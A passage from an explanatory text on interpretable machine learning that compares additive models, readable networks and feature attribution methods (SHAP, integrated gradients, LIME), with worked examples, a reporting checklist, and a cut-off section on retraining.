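The fitting method also affects the curves. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted nine kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) to ten datasets. The four best methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves could be very different.

Two models were trained to predict reoffending on a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a "greedy" version of the EBM, which at each step improves the curve of whichever feature reduces the error most, showed almost none. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.5%, far too close to decide between them. The greedy method can leave race out because other features correlated with it carry much of the same information. The flat curve describes exactly how little the model uses race,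 but it does not mean that the data has no racial pattern.

The standard EBM adjusts the features in turn, which gives each one a chance to contribute. Chang and colleagues argue that this is safer, because models that concentrate on a few features can do worse for small groups. On the Florida data, the greedy version's prediction loss was 0.5% higher than the standard version's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy version did better for the 11 Native American defendants. The evidence from US census data is somewhat stronger, with the greedy version's loss 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

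Fitting methods also differ in whether they can show a sudden jump. In a set of intensive care records, someone had filled in missing values of a lung function measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skipped this measurement for healthier patients, so risk drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM showed the drop, while the spline smoothed it away and distorted its curve between about 300 and 600. The EBM's jagged curve is more useful to a modeller checking what a column contains.

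But jagged curves can also mislead. The EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Their explanation is plausible, but one of their experiments weakens it. When they replaced the real outcomes with outcomes generated from a smooth spline model, the tree-based methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A dip at a round number is therefore a reason to ask a doctor about treatment thresholds, but it doesn't show that a threshold caused the dip.

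Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods overall, but the Wisconsin data are a partial exception. When they generated outcomes for those samples from five known additive models and checked how well each method recovered the true curves, logistic regression had the best worst-case result and the EBM tied for the worst. A sensible precaution is to fit at least two kinds of additive model and distrust any part of a curve's shape that appears in only one of them.

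### Reading an ordinary network region by region

An ordinary network mixes all its features in every hidden unit, so it has no separate curves to plot. A very small one can still be read exactly. Consider a network with two hidden units:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ divide the inputs into four regions. Within each region, the network computes a linear formula.

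| Region | Output | Effect of raising x₁ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ below 1, x₁ below x₂ | 0 | none |
| x₁ + x₂ above 1, x₁ below x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | output rises |
| x₁ + x₂ below 1, x₁ above x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | output falls |
| x₁ + x₂ above 1, x₁ above x₂ | 2x₂ − 1 | none |

At the point (1, 0.5), both units are on, and x₁ cancels out of the formula, leaving 2x₂ − 1. At (0.5, 1), only the first unit is on, and x₁ affects the output as much as x₂ does. The importance of x₁ in this network therefore depends on the input, even though the weight on x₁ is 1 in both hidden units.

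Each formula is exact only inside its region. At (1, 0.8), x₁ again has no local effect and the output is 0.6. But lowering x₁ to 0.5 halves the output to 0.3, because the input crosses into a region where x₁ matters. The explanation "x₁ has no effect here" would therefore hold for tiny changes but not for the larger ones people usually have in mind.

The table is complete, so for this network it is as good as a set of curves. But such tables grow quickly. With two inputs, ten hidden units can create up to 56 regions, and 64 units can create up to 2,081. With the 30 Wisconsin features and a single layer of 30 hidden units, there can be 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) regions, each with its own 30-term formula. The dataset has only 569 samples, so almost all of those regions would contain none, and the formula for one patient might not apply to the next.

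One way to keep a network readable is to restrict its connections. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, give each small subnetwork one weighted sum of the features instead of one feature, and then add the subnetworks' outputs. This allows interactions, but a reader has to recognise them. In a simulated example whose true formula included a product of two features, the network was almost as accurate as the noise allowed. It represented the product with two quadratic curves, using an identity such as:

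xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Infinitely many other pairs of weighted sums would have worked, so Vaughan and colleagues distinguish between explaining what a network computes and recovering the rule that generated the data.

Another option is to approximate the whole network with a short formula. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the best-fitting linear or quadratic formula for a network with one hidden layer, under assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the quadratic formula explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. With 30 named features, a quadratic formula would have 496 coefficients, far fewer than a billion regions but still too many to take in. Even if it explained 95% of the variance, the rest could be concentrated in a few unusual patients.

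### XNNTab: naming the parts of a hidden layer

A more recent proposal is to leave the network unrestricted and put names on its hidden activity. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that other researchers had used to find interpretable features inside language models. It rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many parts, of which only some should be active for any one input. The method has these steps:

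1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Train the sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activity of the last hidden layer from its parts.
3. Adjust the output layer so that it works with the reconstructed activity.
4. Merge the last two linear steps into one, so that the output is a weighted sum of the parts, followed by the usual conversion to probabilities.
5. For each part, collect the training samples that activate it strongly, and search for a short rule over the named features that picks them out.

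In a model that predicts whether a person has a high income, for instance, one part gets the rule "not married, education level below 13 and capital gains of at most 8,028".

The method loses little accuracy. Elhadri and colleagues tested it on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | XNNTab | Plain network | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
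|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 |
| Credit risk | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 |
| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 |
| Car ratings | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 |

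XNNTab matches the plain network and mostly beats the two readable models, logistic regression and a single decision tree. But those are weak baselines, and the comparison doesn't include an EBM or any other additive model with curves, so it can't show that XNNTab is more accurate than the best readable alternative.

Elhadri and colleagues call the model "fully interpretable". The weighted sum in step 4 is exact, but the rules in step 5 don't describe the parts exactly. The rule search accepts only rules with perfect precision, meaning that every sample that fits the rule activates the part strongly. But samples that activate the part strongly often don't fit the rule. The income rule quoted above covers 76% of the samples that strongly activate its part. Another part's rule, "female, aged 18 or under and working at most 24 hours a week", covers only 236 of 978 such samples, or 24%.

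A true-or-false rule also can't fully describe a part's activation, which is a number that affects the output even when it is too low to count as strong. The accuracy figures are for the network with its real activations. A direct test of the rules would be to replace each activation with its rule and measure how much the predictions change.

The explanations can also be long. An average prediction involves 3 active parts on the spam data, 29 on the income data and 115 on the forest data. Many parts overlap. Three of the income rules describe unmarried people with less education and differ mainly in their age limit (31, 34 or 37). An earlier version of the work, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), suggests pruning such redundant rules. The later paper acknowledges that the rules come after the fact and are "not always complete".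 XNNTab's rules are useful hints about what a hidden part responds to, but anyone relying on them needs to test them like any other explanation of a network.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Networks are so difficult to explain that perhaps nobody should use one for important decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people should use directly readable models instead, and that they usually lose nothing by doing so.

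Part of the argument for models that can be read directly is that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it agreed with the black box everywhere, the two would be equivalent, and people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Even where the outputs match, the explanation may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

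Rudin defines an explanation as a substitute model, and this argument works against explanations of that kind. It doesn't rule out exact explanations that cover only some inputs. The formula 2x₂ − 1 matches the two-unit network exactly near (1, 0.5), although it couldn't replace the whole network. Such explanations are incomplete, however. A reader who goes through all the curves of an additive model can find a problem that nobody was looking for, such as the asthma effect, while explanations of individual cases reveal it only if someone examines the right cases.

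Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but many may not know the program leaves it out. With a readable model, they could see this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does.

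### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her work on failures of New York's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of each other in accuracy, and the larger gains came from reading the models, which helped reveal faults in the data that could then be corrected.

Comparisons since then mostly support her. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the EBM and boosted trees that allow interactions both averaged an AUC of 86.6% over ten datasets. On the Wisconsin data, plain logistic regression scored 99.7% and the two methods that allow interactions scored 99.3%. On one set of intensive care records, however, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) scored 86.0%, while no additive model scored above 83.5%.

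Interactions are a likely reason for such gaps, since none of the additive models in that study had pair terms. House prices are an even clearer case, because location depends on latitude and longitude together, and a separate curve for each can't pick out a single city. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy when complex interactions dominate but remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones. A few pair terms can close part of the gap, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that additive models rarely handle more than a few, and that decision trees suit complicated combinations of categories better.

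The largest recent comparison of readable models, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short mathematical formula) were consistently the best at predicting quantities. For predicting classes, such as benign or malignant, the ranking of methods was not stable, and the properties of a dataset were of little help in choosing a method in advance, so a modeller has to try several. Billa and colleagues removed columns and rows with missing values, and discarded datasets that would have lost too much data, so their results may not apply to hospital records with many missing values.

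Billa and colleagues found that methods which explicitly search for a small, readable model take much longer to train, and call this an "interpretability tax". For a small dataset, the extra training time is modest and is only needed once. The harder obstacle may be commercial, since, as Rudin points out, a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can apply.

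### Readable models that nobody can read

A more serious objection is that "readable" models are often too complicated to read. With 30 features, an additive model has 30 curves and up to 435 surfaces for pairs of features. The curves describe the model exactly, but that is of little use to a reader who can't take them in. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even individual surfaces in standard models are too irregular for anyone to interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a single smooth bump, which may be lopsided. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

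Medicine has a stricter standard still. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, point out that a doctor at the bedside can't easily multiply age by 0.41 or look up values on a dozen curves. They use a language model to propose yes-or-no rules, test each rule on patient data, and combine a few of them into a checklist with one point per rule. One such checklist predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis:

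- lung function has fallen at least 15% from its five-year best
- lung function is at most 50% of the predicted value
- lung function is at most 30% of the predicted value
- the patient has needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home

Two points mean high risk, and lung function of 30% or less always earns two points, so it is enough by itself. A careful reader can see this at once, but few readers could find such a consequence in a set of 30 curves. On eight prediction tasks, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report AUCs comparable to those of more flexible readable models. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly have a language model write and revise a short program of explicit rules, and they report accuracy comparable to the best standard methods on medical data.

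A short model suits someone who has to apply it, but an auditor looking for bias may learn more from a longer one. Rudin recommends models with few terms because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The greedy EBM on the Florida data, however, concentrated on fewer features, and its flat curve for race could hide a pattern that a fuller model revealed. A modeller can fit both a short and a long model to the same data.

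A practical way to choose is to fit a readable model and an unrestricted one and compare them on new data. For the Wisconsin samples, the readable model does no worse, so there is no reason to use a network that then has to be explained. For the intensive care records, the gap is at least 2.5 percentage points, and the next step is to add a few pair terms to the readable model and compare again. If a gap remains, someone has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using a model whose explanations may be wrong.

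## Computing an attribution and reading it correctly

People who choose a network for its accuracy still have to explain its predictions, usually with an attribution. Computing one takes seconds for a small model. Reading the result is harder, because common methods can give different numbers for the same prediction and all be correct.

### Four methods applied to one function

Take f = x₁·x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where the output is 6.

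The simplest method is gradient times input. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes, which here is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

attribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂. The total is 12, twice the output, so these numbers aren't shares of the prediction. The method can also miss an important feature. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f = 1 − e^(−5x), so raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993. But the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the model's only feature gets almost no credit.

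Integrated gradients avoids this problem by following the gradient all the way from a baseline b to the case x:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, the software does the following:

1. It marks evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the case.
2. It computes the gradient at each point and averages the results for each feature.
3. It multiplies each average by the feature's distance from the baseline.

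With a baseline of (0, 0), the point a fraction α of the way to the input (2, 3) is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ there is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ averages 1, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to the output, 6. A method is called complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

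Completeness is a quick check on the arithmetic. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tables of data, approximates the integral with 50 steps and takes the gradient at the end of each step. For the product, this method gives each input an attribution of 3.06. The total is 2% too high, and more steps would reduce the error.

The Shapley value adds the features one at a time:

attribution of xᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier features and xᵢ) − v(earlier features)]

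Here v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are absent, which for now means set to their baseline values. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2·0 − 0·0 = 0, and x₂ then adds 6. In the other order, x₂ adds 0 and x₁ adds 6. Each feature's average is again 3.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires v for every subset of features, and the 30 Wisconsin features have about 1.07 billion subsets. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which features are present. It would give exact values if it used every subset, but sampling introduces some random error. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly, but only for models made of decision trees.

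LIME draws points z around the case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model in which closer points count more. It picks the slopes β that minimise:

sum over all z of closeness(z) × (β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ − f(z))², plus a penalty for large slopes

At a point (2 + a, 3 + b) near (2, 3), the product is (2 + a)(3 + b) = 6 + 3a + 2b + ab. If the points scatter evenly in all directions, the ab term averages out and the slopes are 3 and 2, ignoring the penalty. These slopes are rates of change, so they need not add up to the output.

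| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 and 6 | uses no baseline | rate × value |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 | share of a difference |
| Shapley value | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 | share of a difference |
| LIME | 3 and 2 | uses no baseline | rate of change |

The raw sizes of SHAP values and LIME coefficients aren't comparable because their units differ. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), for example, SHAP values are in units of probability, while LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the feature. Converting slopes to per-standard-deviation units can alone reverse a ranking. If x₁ had a standard deviation of 0.5 and x₂ had one of 2, LIME's slopes of 3 and 2 would become 1.5 and 4.

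### The baseline and the output scale

The third column of the table uses a baseline of (1, 1), where the output is 1, so the features now share a difference of 5. For integrated gradients, the gradient for x₁ averages 2 along the path and x₁ is 1 away from its baseline, which gives 2. The gradient for x₂ averages 1.5 and x₂ is 2 away, which gives 3. For the Shapley values, adding x₁ first raises the output by 1, and adding x₂ then raises it by 4. In the other order, x₂ raises it by 2 and x₁ by 3, so the averages are also 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The two features were tied before, and now x₂ is ahead, although the model and the case are the same.

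The choice of baseline can change an attribution's sign. For the example sample in the two-feature Wisconsin model, the attributions are +2.0 for radius and −1.0 for texture relative to the average sample, but 1.0 × 18.3 = +18.3 and 0.2 × 20.7 = +4.1 relative to a baseline of zero. The second comparison is useless because no nucleus has a radius of zero, but software that defaults to a zero baseline will still make it. If the modeller first rescales every feature to average zero, the same default gives the average sample. A report that mentions a zero baseline is therefore incomplete unless it also describes how the data were prepared.

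The right baseline depends on what the reader wants to compare the sample with. The average sample suits explaining why a prediction is unusual, while an average benign sample suits explaining how the sample differs from a typical benign one.

Many programs compute attributions against each case in a baseline set and average the results, which isn't the same as using the average case as the baseline. For the product, the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2) give attributions of (3, 3) and (0, 2), which average to (1.5, 2.5). The average baseline, (1, 1), gives (2, 3).

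The choice of output matters as well. On the score scale, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree about the Wisconsin sample. On the probability scale, they have a rise from 0.27 to 0.50 to explain, and they split it differently:

Shapley value: radius +0.42, texture −0.19

integrated gradients: radius +0.46, texture −0.23

Both lists add up to 0.23. They differ because integrated gradients changes the two features together, while the Shapley value changes each one fully before changing the next. So the two methods can give different attributions even for a logistic regression whose formula is known.

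### What it means for a feature to be absent

An absent feature can be replaced with a single baseline value, but most SHAP software draws replacement values from a dataset. It does this in one of two ways, which Chen and colleagues compared. Independent replacement ignores the features that are present, while conditional replacement takes them into account. Papers often call the first "marginal" or "interventional" and the second "conditional" or "observational".

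Suppose the model is f = x₁. The data also contain x₂, both features are standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The case to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. Conditional replacement takes into account that x₁ averages 0.9 when x₂ is 1.

| Features present | Expected output, independent | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
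| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. With conditional replacement, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.55. Feature x₂ adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.45 even though the model never uses it.

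Independent replacement is appropriate for finding which inputs the model responds to, and conditional replacement for finding which inputs carry information about its output. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) distinguishes their uses in much the same way, as Chen and colleagues did.

Other researchers have argued that one choice is better in general. Chen and colleagues list Janzing, Sundararajan and Datta among the defenders of independent replacement, and Aas and Frye among those who use conditional replacement. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), people once treated independent replacement as only an easier-to-compute approximation to conditional replacement. Its defenders then pointed out that it always gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*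 (2022) adds that it can help a modeller find bugs by showing whether a model depends on body mass index or on weight when the two are correlated.

The argument for conditional replacement is that independent replacement runs the model on impossible inputs. In the example, when x₁ is 1, x₂ nearly always lies between 0 and 1.8, but independent replacement is as likely to insert −1 as 1. This does no harm when f = x₁. But a network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and the attribution then includes that behaviour. In the Wisconsin data, independent replacement would combine a large nuclear radius with a perimeter too short for it. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately build a model that yields misleading attributions.

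Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, reject every score that relies on such artificial cases, including LIME and the usual versions of SHAP. They concede that those methods serve a different aim, understanding the model across all possible inputs, but think this aim has few practical uses. For each feature separately, their own method measures how common the case's value is among cases the model puts in the same class, then subtracts how common it is among the rest.

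That avoids impossible inputs, but it can fail to describe the model. For XOR, with all four input combinations equally common, each input value is equally common in both classes, so both inputs would score zero even though the output depends entirely on them. A feature the model ignores would also get credit if it is correlated with one the model uses.

Independent replacement is the better default for someone who wants to know what a model does, provided they check how unrealistic the artificial cases are. It is also much easier to compute, because conditional replacement requires estimating how every subset of features depends on every other. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use independent replacement by default but offer an alternative that follows the paths through the trees. Two analysts can therefore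 report different "SHAP values" for the same model and patient just because their settings differ.

Users' preferences aren't a reliable guide here. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version of SHAP that analysts rated clearest draws each absent feature separately. It ignores even the correlations among the absent features, so it produces more impossible inputs than ordinary independent replacement does.

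### Why a positive attribution doesn't mean "more is higher"

A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising it would lower the output, contrary to what many readers assume. For example, the one-feature model f = 2 − |x − 2| rises to a peak at x = 2 and then falls. A network with two hidden units can compute it exactly, as 2 − ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x). The output is 1 at x = 3 and 0 at the baseline, x = 0. Because x is the only feature, every complete method must attribute the whole difference, +1, to it. But raising x from 3 to 3.5 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5.

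The model f = x/3 has the same outputs at 0 and 3, and so the same attribution of +1, but in this model raising x raises the output. A reader who sees only "+1" can't tell which of the two models produced it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem concerns someone who uses an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near a case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". It has three conditions:

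- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline's values for it lie outside the neighbourhood in question. If the baseline is the training data, a single suitable sample is enough.
- The set of models under consideration is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

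Specificity here is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the person correctly identifies it. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. The theorem is that for every possible rule for reading the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule beats guessing in the worst case. The proof generalises the example above. For any behaviour near the case and any target number, Bilodeau and colleagues tilt the function outside the neighbourhood until the attribution equals the target. They can then build two models that behave in opposite ways near the case but have the same attribution, so no rule can distinguish them.

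The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP with independent replacement, because both are complete and linear. It doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP with conditional replacement but didn't prove one.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The attribution of +1 in the example correctly measures the difference between the output at 3 and the output at 0. The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole set of models, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead for any particular trained network.

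Knowledge about the model can remove the problem. In the Wisconsin regression, dividing texture's attribution by its distance from the average gives −1.0 / −5.0 = 0.2, which is the weight. Raising texture therefore raises the score even though its attribution is negative. This calculation doesn't work for an additive model whose curves can bend freely, and the models built in the proof are sums of single-feature curves. But a reader of an additive model can look at the whole curve instead of relying on one number from it.

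The theorem doesn't show that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same attribution for f = 2 − |x − 2|, and neither gives the direction of the curve at x = 3.

A further result, from Bilodeau and colleagues, suggests that the problem isn't limited to contrived models. They considered simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time.

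They also trained ten small networks on each of five standard tabular datasets, including credit approval and the age of abalone. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or after a decrease. Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the answer little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. The comparison favours these two methods because they measure something close to the effect of small changes. But people use SHAP for such questions too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

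### Asking the model directly

An alternative to attribution is to state the question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For f = 2 − |x − 2|, the question might be whether a slightly higher x would raise the output. The outputs at x = 2.5, 3 and 3.5 are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so raising x in this range lowers the output.

The number of runs needed depends on how many features change at once. Suppose that the inputs and the output are on scales from 0 to 1 and that the output never changes faster than the input. Five evenly spaced runs are then enough to tell whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 has no effect or changes the output by at least 0.01 at some point. If the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in that range, it changes by at least 0.005 at the nearest run. If ten features can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random runs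 detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A small model can complete that many runs quickly.

A direct query can still describe a nucleus that may not exist, such as one with a larger radius but the same perimeter. However, the reader can see the unrealistic combination in the query, which isn't possible in an attribution.

An attribution can still suggest which questions to ask. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used SHAP this way to help predict falls from the records of 245,614 Scottish patients. They trained a large collection of decision trees and computed SHAP values for selected low-risk and high-risk patients. Of 58 features, 22 had negligible values in both groups. A small SHAP value doesn't prove a feature is dispensable, so they removed all 22 from a standard survival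 model and refitted it. Its C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.000).

The test supports the practical conclusion that the simpler model doesn't need those features. It doesn't show that the trees made no use of them, because Yan and colleagues removed the features from a different model.

### When methods disagree about one fixed model

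Many users run several attribution methods on the same prediction and hope that the results agree. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 22 almost always did this and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists paid attention to which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their attributions. All but one thought that the raw values from different methods were not directly comparable.

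Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how much two explanations agree, including feature agreement, the share of top features they have in common, and sign agreement, the share they have in common with the same sign. For the Wisconsin sample, the gradients of the score are 1.0 and 0.2, while integrated gradients gives +2.0 and −1.0. The two methods have the same top two features in the same order but agree on the sign of only one, so feature agreement is 1 and sign agreement is 0.5. Both signs for texture are correct. The gradient is positive because a higher texture would raise the score, and integrated gradients is negative because this sample's texture is lower than average.

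They then compared six methods on the same fixed models. One model was a network trained on seven features of 4,937 defendants to predict whether the COMPAS program would rate them as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients. But the methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with those in the second. One would expect this pattern from the difference in units, since the first pair measures rates of change and the second measures contributions.

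Disagreement was at least as strong for networks as for logistic regression, and it was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

Newer measurements are similar. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) averaged explanations of a credit-risk model over 100 test cases. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, meaning the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. With so few features, that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.18). A clearer disagreement is that LIME's most important feature, a yes-or-no column for owning a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP. That column appears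 to be one of several one-hot columns for housing, so some of the gap may come from how each method divides credit among them.

Disagreement can also come from parts of the model far from the case. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) placed a small bump in an otherwise simple function of two features and moved it in a circle around the baseline, explaining the same distant point, (1, 1), each time. The integrated gradients attributions changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, although the function near the point stayed the same. Their own method starts with broad averages over the data and gradually narrows them to the case, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Their method is also complete, so for a model with a single feature, completeness would still fully determine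 the attribution, which couldn't show whether the curve was rising or falling.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a sensible order for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output (score or probability) and use the same grouping of features.
2. Compare their baselines and their ways of replacing absent features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
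4. Treat the disagreement as real only if it remains when all of these match.

For the third step, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* provides a useful threshold. It runs each explanation several times with different random seeds, compares the results, and counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences caused by the seeds alone.

### A reporting checklist, filled in

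Most of these misreadings are possible because published attributions often leave out the choices behind them. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study should report. Here they are for the Shapley values of the two-feature Wisconsin model, +2.0 for radius and −1.0 for texture.

| Item | What to report | Entry for the Wisconsin sample |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, output and case | Logistic regression with weights 1.0 and 0.2; the score, not the probability; one sample |
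| R2 | Features and display | Worst radius (18.3) and worst texture (20.7); signed values, not rescaled |
| R3 | Baseline | The average sample: radius 16.3, texture 25.7, score −1 |
| R4 | Meaning of "absent" | The feature takes its average value, whatever the other feature is |
| R5 | Path or sampling | Both possible orders of the two features |
| R6 | Formal properties | Complete and linear; a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero |
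| R7 | Approximation error | None; 2.0 − 1.0 equals the score difference of 1.0 |
| R8 | Sanity check | Swapping the two weights changes the attributions to +0.4 and −5.0, so they depend on the model |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Setting radius to its average lowers the score by 2.0, and doing the same for texture raises it by 1.0; a radius change of 0.1 changes its attribution by 0.1 |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Radius nearly duplicates perimeter and area, which the model leaves out |

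Several entries would be harder to fill in for a network with all 30 features. R5 and R7 would need the number of sampled subsets, the random seeds and the resulting error. R4 would need a reason for running the model on nuclei whose radius and perimeter don't fit together. R9 would need a proper experiment, because a network's response to changing several features at once is not the sum of its responses to changing each one.

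R10 would also need a warning about rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models on the Wisconsin data. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48% of the time.

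## Refitting the model and seeing whether the explanation survives

Retraining a model can make worst perimeter and worst area swap places in the ranking, even when the SHAP values are correct for each trained model. Attributions also change between training runs with gradient descent in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### Two starting points, one set of predictions

Suppose two features are exact copies, so that x₁ = x₂ for every patient, and the model is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With the squared error ½(f − y)², a training step subtracts step size × (f − y) × feature value from each weight, which is the same form as for logistic regression.

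Because x₁ = x₂, training changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum changes until the predictions are right, but their difference stays at its starting value. If the correct output is y = x₁, the weights have to add up to 1.

| Starting weights | Difference | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
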